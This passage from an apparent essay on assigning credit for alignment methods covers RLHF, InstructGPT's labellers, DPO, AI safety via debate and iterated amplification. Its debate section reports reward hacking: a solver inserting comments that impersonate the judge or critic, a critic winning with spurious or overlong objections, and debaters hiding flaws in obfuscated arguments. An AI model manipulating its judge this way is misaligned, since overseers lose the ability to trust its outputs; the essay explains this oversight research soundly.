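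Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid methods that carried one. Strengthening the drift penalty did not fully cure it. They had more success by adding a second term to the objective, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text from its original training:

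objective = average of R(x, y) over the model's answers + γ × average of log π(x) over pre-training text

The number γ sets the weight of the second term. This removed most of the losses.

Other improvements were smaller. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when answers had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request, and it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. It would usually follow a harmful instruction. Labellers had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, although they prioritised truth and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

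Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, so adopting the method takes little extra computing. Paying customers were using these models, so the 2022 work brought RLHF into deployment.

### The paid labellers

All of these results depended on the labellers. Scale AI managed the freelancers who did the labelling for the 2019 paper, which thanks Scale's staff but does not name the freelancers. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and thanked 36 contractors by name. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people and listed them in the acknowledgements as people "without whom this work would not have been possible", which is almost what Harris had said of Heatley and penicillin.

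A rule that credits everyone whose work was necessary would include the labellers, along with the customers who supplied prompts and the engineers who ran the computers. The labellers would get no credit for originating the method, but whether they deserve some for implementing it is harder to decide. The researchers defined what counted as a good answer and kept the labellers who agreed with them, so the labellers' part looks more like skilled labour than authorship. But the labellers' habits shaped the 2019 model in a way that nobody intended, and by 2022 they were also writing prompts and example answers, so InstructGPT learned directly from their writing. This seems enough for a small share of the credit for implementation, though labellers do not appear in author lists, the record that most counts would use.

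The labellers would be hard to classify by discipline. Most of the 21 labellers from 2020 who answered a survey had a university degree, but the published results do not include what they studied.

### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. That month, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more profitable. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Credit for ChatGPT's success also meant blame, so the critics attributed more of that success to his work than he did.

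Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF was responsible for most of it. Christiano pointed to other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users and made it very easy to try, while earlier models were mainly for software developers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, which few people had noticed. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

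The two sides could roughly test their claims by comparing two models that OpenAI had offered developers. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 by imitation and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another participant had found 002 unimpressive in conversation, then noticed a clear difference on ChatGPT's first day.

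This comparison cannot settle the question, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The examples that 002 imitated also included model outputs that labellers had given the top rating, so both models used human feedback, and the comparison bears only on what reinforcement learning added. Christiano could be right that this step made a modest difference even if human feedback as a whole made a large one.

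The InstructGPT experiments provide better evidence because the models came from the same version of GPT-3. Labellers preferred full InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But the imitation model had seen only about 13,000 prompts, and more examples might have narrowed the gap. A fair test would have put as much effort into demonstrations as into comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that they lacked the resources to do this.

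Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became hostile to users in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as an outside observer guessed, then RLHF might matter more for preventing disastrous answers than for producing good ones, a benefit that average preference scores would barely show. Others replied that Sydney also repeated itself, which even text-davinci-002 did not do, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

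Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without Christiano. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman shared the safety motives of Christiano's circle, so a team at an unconnected organisation would be more convincing evidence. Relying mostly on intuition, Christiano eventually estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

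RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and may have made it safe enough to release. ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in other important ways, so the people who proposed RLHF and those who made it work can claim only part of ChatGPT's success.

### What remains of the 2017 algorithm

The 2020 and 2022 papers leave out some of the 2017 team's own additions. They train one reward model at a time instead of averaging three, and their formula no longer includes a 10% chance that people answer at random. They keep the general procedure and the Bradley-Terry formula.

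*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several later methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It relies on a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019 to estimate how well their training could do: with the drift penalty, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this formula gives the reward that would justify a given change in an answer's probability. DPO puts that implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly until the formula predicts people's choices.

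Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A ten times more likely than it was under the starting model and answer B ten times less likely. The implied rewards are 0.23 and −0.23, and the formula gives a 61% chance that a person prefers A. If people choose A more often than that, training raises A's probability relative to B's.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it only works where a program can check the answer, and the tests may be incomplete.

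| Component | 2017 algorithm | OpenAI, 2019–22 | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reward model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Developers can combine these methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with automatic checks for mathematics and code and reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Some developers also let an AI system make the comparisons. The leading companies publish too little about their training to show how much each method contributed to their models in 2026. Learning from comparisons is still the natural choice for qualities such as tone or tact, which nobody can write a program to check,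 so the 2017 team and its predecessors keep their claim to credit there. Their claim is much weaker for a model's skill at mathematics or programming if that skill came from automatic checks.

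## Debate: the 2018 proposal and the later tests

RLHF relies on people who can tell good output from bad. OpenAI's labellers found it hard to compare summaries in 2019, and few people could check a proof thousands of pages long. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to help people judge such work in *AI safety via debate* (2018): two AI systems argue about an answer, each pointing out the other's mistakes. The researchers came up with the idea while trying to understand iterated amplification, another proposal for supervising AI systems on hard tasks.

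All three proposers worked at OpenAI, and two of them had also co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. None of them co-wrote the papers on the main later debate experiments, so debate has a sharper split between proposers and builders than RLHF does. Debate also took longer to develop, since a version that arguably counts as a working method appeared only in 2026.

### The rules of the game

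The simplest version has a human judge and two debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and chooses a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The instructions might tell the judge to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. A single model can play both sides and learn by competing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did to master Go. After training, developers need only the answer from step 2, so users don't have to read the debate.

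Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change it again.

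The debaters follow a single line of argument through the points on which they disagree, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. A debate can therefore be short even when the complete case for an answer is too long for anyone to read.

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true with human judges, a lying debater will tend to lose and training will reward honesty. Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a particular setting. They also hoped that both debaters would do best by telling the truth, that self-play could find honest strategies, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safeguards.

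### The argument from complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies computational problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, which is the usual standard for efficiency. The class P contains the problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one would take far too long. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

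Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which outputs "true" or "false". They then compared which questions H can settle when it is given different kinds of help.

| What the judge does | Formula | Class | Corresponding training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers question q alone | H(q) | P | Imitating human answers |
| Checks an answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Learning from human preferences |
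| Hears x and one reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Debate with two statements |
| Hears a debate whose length grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

Alice wins a debate with two statements if there is (∃) a statement x that makes the judge H output "true" for every (∀) reply y that Bob could give. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀, which allows the judge to settle harder questions.

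The 2018 paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer, provided the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. The proof is two sentences long because a standard textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a quantified Boolean formula, which can be read as a game between two players. The mathematics was therefore not new, but the paper was original in treating the two players as AI systems in training and the judge as their human supervisor.

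### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting the prime numbers up to some limit. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but cannot test an astronomical number of them. In a debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half the same way.

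Suppose the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Alice claims that there are seven.

| Alice's disputed claim | True count | How Alice divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 6 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
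| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now has to check only whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. In earlier steps, the judge only had to check that each pair of numbers added up to the claim before it. Alice could have put the false prime elsewhere, but Bob would have found it there too. If she had given the true total and every true count, Bob could not have challenged her successfully.

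Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), the debate takes 100 rounds, while the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps to find the answer directly.

The debaters still have to do the work that the judge is spared, since Alice has to know the true counts and Bob has to know which of hers are false. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that a theory of debate should be about learning, because a model first has to learn how to play well. The theorem alone therefore does not show that people could supervise any model that solves PSPACE problems.

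### What the proposers tested themselves

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network that saw only those few pixels. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

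| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The improvement from 59.4% to 88.9% is large, especially because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. The commitment rule accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and most of it with four, because a liar that can change its claim during the game is much harder to beat.

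The debaters chose their pixels with a search program rather than a trained model. The program tried 10,000 continuations per move and could query the judge during the search. The experiment shows that honest players have an advantage in this game when both sides play nearly as well as possible, but it did not test whether a model could learn to play well. It also involved no language and no human judge.

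The team built a website where people could try a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog, using ordinary conversation and a single revealed pixel. They played it informally and found lying extremely difficult, but left formal experiments to others. They concluded that debate was still "proposal only for the natural language case". They were unusually clear about how much remained to be done, which makes credit easier to divide. The 2018 paper proposed debate and first demonstrated it in a toy setting, while almost all of the implementation came later.

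### Tests with a hidden text, 2022–2024

In 2018, AI systems were still too weak at language for the intended experiment, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater ability. Several later teams did this with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

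The earliest results were disappointing. In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write the arguments and other people judge them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, with a design that Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not, but the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser is assigned one answer to defend, with a 50% chance that it is wrong. Michael uses this as a stand-in for RLHF, where a person also hears only one side.

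Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to advisers who obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. But debate helped only when the debaters were skilled people, not when they were GPT-4.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues got positive results with language models as debaters, again with a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate. The central claim predicts this, since better arguing should help the honest side more.

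Another 2024 paper, by a team that also included Zachary Kenton, removed the hidden text from many of its tests and used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate had some advantage over consultancy, but it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that part of the earlier benefit came from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than from checking arguments better. This matters because future judges may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it.

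### From judging debates to training on them

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the early tests only had existing models argue. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an early attempt at training, which did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. The work built on the 2018 proposal and a newer research agenda from Anthropic and New York University, and the update's acknowledgements include Irving.

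A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael gave a first demonstration that language models could learn to debate in a way that helps a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they wrote that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly increased judge accuracy. They trained models on QuALITY questions with two possible answers, assigning each debater the wrong answer half of the time, and used a variant of direct preference optimization, a technique borrowed from the RLHF tradition. The original proposal aimed to improve the models' own answers, and they did not test whether that happened.

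In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested untrained models again to find out when debate gives a weak judge better information. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In debates, but not in consultancies, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge, who could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

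| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

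Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. It helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without verifying them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

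They also found that rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. This is awkward for the 2018 theory, which relies on long debates for its power. However, it may only mean that these problems did not require many steps of argument, or that current models do not yet use extra turns well.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, which is some evidence for debate training. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, an early warning of what such training might teach a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and believe that Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

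### The 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder problems to see whether debate could reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking is a particular danger when the judge is a weaker AI system, because a stronger model may find it easier to fool the judge than to solve the problem.

The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them alone, and the model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

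One training step with debate works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, in the role of solver.
2. A second copy of the model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
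5. Training adjusts the shared model so that it does better in both roles.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge voted on the solution alone. The researchers also trained a model with verified rewards, which gave an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
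| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak slightly, by about 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and verified rewards. The evidence is three baseline runs, four debate runs with somewhat different settings and one run with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but noted that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

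The difference after the peak matters more. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver had learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, this manipulation did not appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

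A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaked, or use the key to provide the reward. Without a key, nobody would know when accuracy had begun to fall. Debate is most useful when there is no key, so comparing the two methods' peak accuracies probably understates its benefit.

This experiment has the best claim so far to being a working method, because it trains a capable model on a difficult task and beats a stated baseline. The main reservation is about how realistic the task is, since developers can already use verified rewards for mathematics with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say the largest open question is whether the benefit carries over to tasks where no program can check the result and the judge may find it harder to recognise a false argument.

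### What the builders had to add

The most important addition was a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's informal account of the same research, adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, since a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no useful signal about which solutions are better.

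The team therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward if it wrote more. The solution had no limit, and the critic could reason at any length in output that the judge did not see. All three limits prevented the collapse. But a critic may sometimes need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake, so the limit could also keep the judge from learning about some errors.

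Other choices mattered too:

- The researchers trained the model four times more slowly than the baseline to keep the two roles stable.
- They trained the critic together with the solver. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.
- They required a winner. Allowing draws did not help either.

They also tried improving the baseline without a critic. In one version, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, much as people do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster. In another version, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered accuracy. Debate's success therefore came from more than giving the judge extra text to read.

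A further experiment gave some support to longer debates. The team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply helped more, although the reply had shown no benefit with the stronger judge. So extra rounds may compensate for a weak judge during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them with untrained models.

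The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It identified skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities and used bold type and capital letters. One set of instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Training overrode these instructions because the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

In the version of debate that works best so far, the critic may lie, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. Developers discard everything except the solver's first answer, so the critic has done its job if that answer has become more accurate. The 2018 proposal also discarded the debate after training, but it let both debaters choose what to argue for, and its proposers hoped that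 both would end up telling the truth.

The builders therefore contributed more than a list of settings. They kept the adversarial game and the weaker judge, but replaced two symmetrical debaters with a solver and a critic and narrowed what the method is meant to guarantee. Another result from the same paper shows that knowing the right answer does not by itself make a debater persuasive, which may make the broader guarantee hard to achieve. When the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers, it quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions but was much slower to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

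### Human judges and weaker models

The DeepMind experiment used no human judges, although the original proposal was about helping people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both human and AI judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

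After reading a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have produced 50%, and 57.6% is not far above that.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and gave more weight to confident judges' votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

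For AI judges with no special instructions, the results varied a great deal:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The comparison with people is uneven, because most of these models could already answer correctly and had little room to improve. The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by about 10 points and GPT-4o by about 7, while the other three proprietary models barely changed. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its results, though debate was clearly less dependable for AI judges than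 for people.

These findings do not contradict those of Kenton and colleagues. Carro's team asked whether a single debate improves a judge's opinion. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge only had to remain hard to fool over many rounds of training, even if its opinions could still be quite poor on average. Carro's findings are still a reason for caution about automated judging, since the models in that study sometimes did worse when given both sides' arguments.

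Human judges also have weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates between language models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect, although training a model to win debates would also favour manipulations that work.

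### What the proposal foresaw

Irving and colleagues discussed at length why debate might fail, so they deserve credit for anticipating several of the later findings. They warned about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. Carro's team later measured both the bias and the remedy. Irving and colleagues also expected reward models to judge most of the debates, and argued that these models could be weaker than the debaters.

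Irving and colleagues saw that speaking second might be an advantage and suggested giving the other player bonus points to offset it, as in Go. Brown-Cohen and Kenton later blamed the critic's dominance partly on this advantage, because the critic can adapt its objections to a solution the solver has already committed to. Another worry was that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by pairing solvers and critics from different points in training, and found no clear sign of them.

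Credit for the word limit is harder to assign. Irving and colleagues included short statements in the game from the beginning and argued that they would make it harder for a powerful system to manipulate the judge psychologically. They did not predict that a critic would win almost every debate just by writing more, or that training would collapse as a result. They can claim credit for the general precaution, but the builders discovered that the method fails without it and found limits that work.

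The proposal's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, remains unproven. The gains from more persuasive debaters in 2024 and the higher accuracy in the DeepMind experiment support it. The critic's successful bluffs and the shift in verdicts that Liu's team produced count against it. Carro and colleagues found that when identical AI judges discussed a debate, minority judges who had the correct answer abandoned it more often than those who had the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Whether the claim holds probably depends on the judge, as the proposers said it might.

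### Later theory: repair or new proposal

Other researchers have also changed the theory. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published doubly-efficient debate, protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The judging is also efficient, because an algorithm does most of the checking and consults a person only a few times.

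The newer theory seems best described as a repair. Irving and colleagues had listed unlimited computing power among the simplifications that later theory should remove. They had also shown that their protocol fails for simulations that involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose a series of events that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together. They left that problem open, and the newer theory also covers systems with randomness.

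A second paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in 2025, dealt with obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may present an argument with so many steps that its opponent cannot find the mistake, even though it knows there must be one. Under the original rules, the opponent then has nothing specific to challenge. Irving and colleagues had asked a similar question, whether a debater might hide a flaw that the other fails to point out.

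In the proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without locating the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as progress on the problem, which suggests the problem is still partly open.

Prover-estimator debate has a better claim to being an origination. Its rules are different enough that a team could implement 2018 debate perfectly without having built it, and specific enough for others to try implementing them. Guan and Hou tried this with language models and reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails*, which they presented as the first complete implementation. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions, but still described the outcome in their subtitle as "incentive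 misalignment". A proposal can therefore count as an origination and still need much more invention.

The people who proposed debate and those who later repaired it overlap. Irving, one of the original proposers, co-authored both of Brown-Cohen's theory papers, which helped to repair the idea. Brown-Cohen is also an author of the 2026 training experiment, along with Harri Edwards and Natasha Jaques. Edwards had commented in detail on the 2018 paper before publication, and OpenAI had adopted Jaques's penalty for drifting from the starting model for RLHF. Crediting only the named authors of each paper would miss some of these connections, though commenting on a draft is a much smaller contribution than running an experiment.

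### Ideas from outside machine learning

The debate proposal draws more on complexity theory than on any experimental work in machine learning. Irving and colleagues also cited psychological research on belief bias, including attempts to predict who is prone to it, and recommended studying when legal arguments do or don't lead to the truth.

The tests with human judges drew most on other fields. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges using research on collective intelligence, which studies when a crowd is more accurate than its members, and measured prior beliefs using research on social cognition. Liu and colleagues chose their manipulations from reviews of bias in human and automated judgment, and modelled the order of speeches on competitive school and college debating formats.

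These fields have so far contributed more to testing debate than to making it work. The training experiments used AI judges, and machine learning researchers found the changes that stabilised the experiments, such as word limits and slower training, by trial and error. Psychology might earn more of the credit if developers train debaters on human verdicts, because developers would then need judges who can resist the techniques Liu's team tested.

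## Amplification, process supervision and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: proposals taken up in part

Debate took eight years to become something close to a working method. Three other proposals have been taken up only in part. Researchers have built one component of iterated amplification, adopted process supervision in an altered form, and tested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on small problems. Anyone counting alignment methods has to decide whether to include these three.

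### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer alone, by letting the person use copies of the model as assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. People may judge such designs badly, and it takes about ten years to find out how a design performs.

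One round of training on this question would go as follows:

1. A person receives the question of which design is better.
2. The person breaks it into narrower questions, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost more in total, and what could go wrong with each.
3. Separate copies of the model answer the narrower questions.
4. The person combines the answers into a verdict, which involves value judgments such as how much risk to accept.
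5. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this verdict directly when it sees the original question.

The model is then a slightly better assistant for the next round. It also trains on the narrower questions in the same way. The person compares total costs, for instance, by asking about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Its answers to those simple questions then help the person answer somewhat harder ones, and the model learns these too. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of people could work out together, though it answers without splitting the question up and may reach the answer in a quite different way.

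Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The method also requires dividing the task into pieces that make sense separately, an approach called factored cognition, and some tasks may not divide this way.

The training loop came from game-playing programs. AlphaZero learned Go by a similar method, in which a search program finds better moves than the model would choose and the model learns to imitate them. That method relies on the rules of Go to determine who won. Christiano and colleagues claimed as their contribution that the loop can work without an outside score, as when the person's own judgment is the only way to decide which transport system is better.

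### A first demonstration on toy tasks

They tested this on five computational tasks. In one, the model is given a list that sends each of 64 items to a new position, and must compute where an item ends up after a given number of moves. For 13 moves, the helper asks the model where the item lands after 6, asks where that position leads after 6 more, and looks up the last move. A question about 6 moves splits into two questions about 3, which the helper can answer by looking up single moves. The model therefore learns to answer questions about 3 moves first, then 6, then 13.

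The helper was a short program instead of a person. A second model learned to imitate how this program split questions and combined answers, then did most of this in its place, so the program was needed only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took at worst modestly more training steps than ordinary training, and about twice as much computing per question.

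These results show that the loop can be stable, which was not obvious, since the model learns from a target that changes with its own answers. They do not test the assumption about people, because the programmers already knew how to divide each task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and left realistic tasks to future work. The paper is therefore a proposal with a first demonstration, like the 2018 paper on debate.

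### Summarising books

Three years later another OpenAI team built one component of amplification for a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The team estimated that having labellers read an entire book before judging one summary would cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers wrote or compared summaries at each level, looking only at the text the model had received for that step. Training otherwise used the same RLHF pipeline that OpenAI had used to summarise Reddit posts. The lower-level summaries thus helped the labeller in the way that assistants help the human in amplification.

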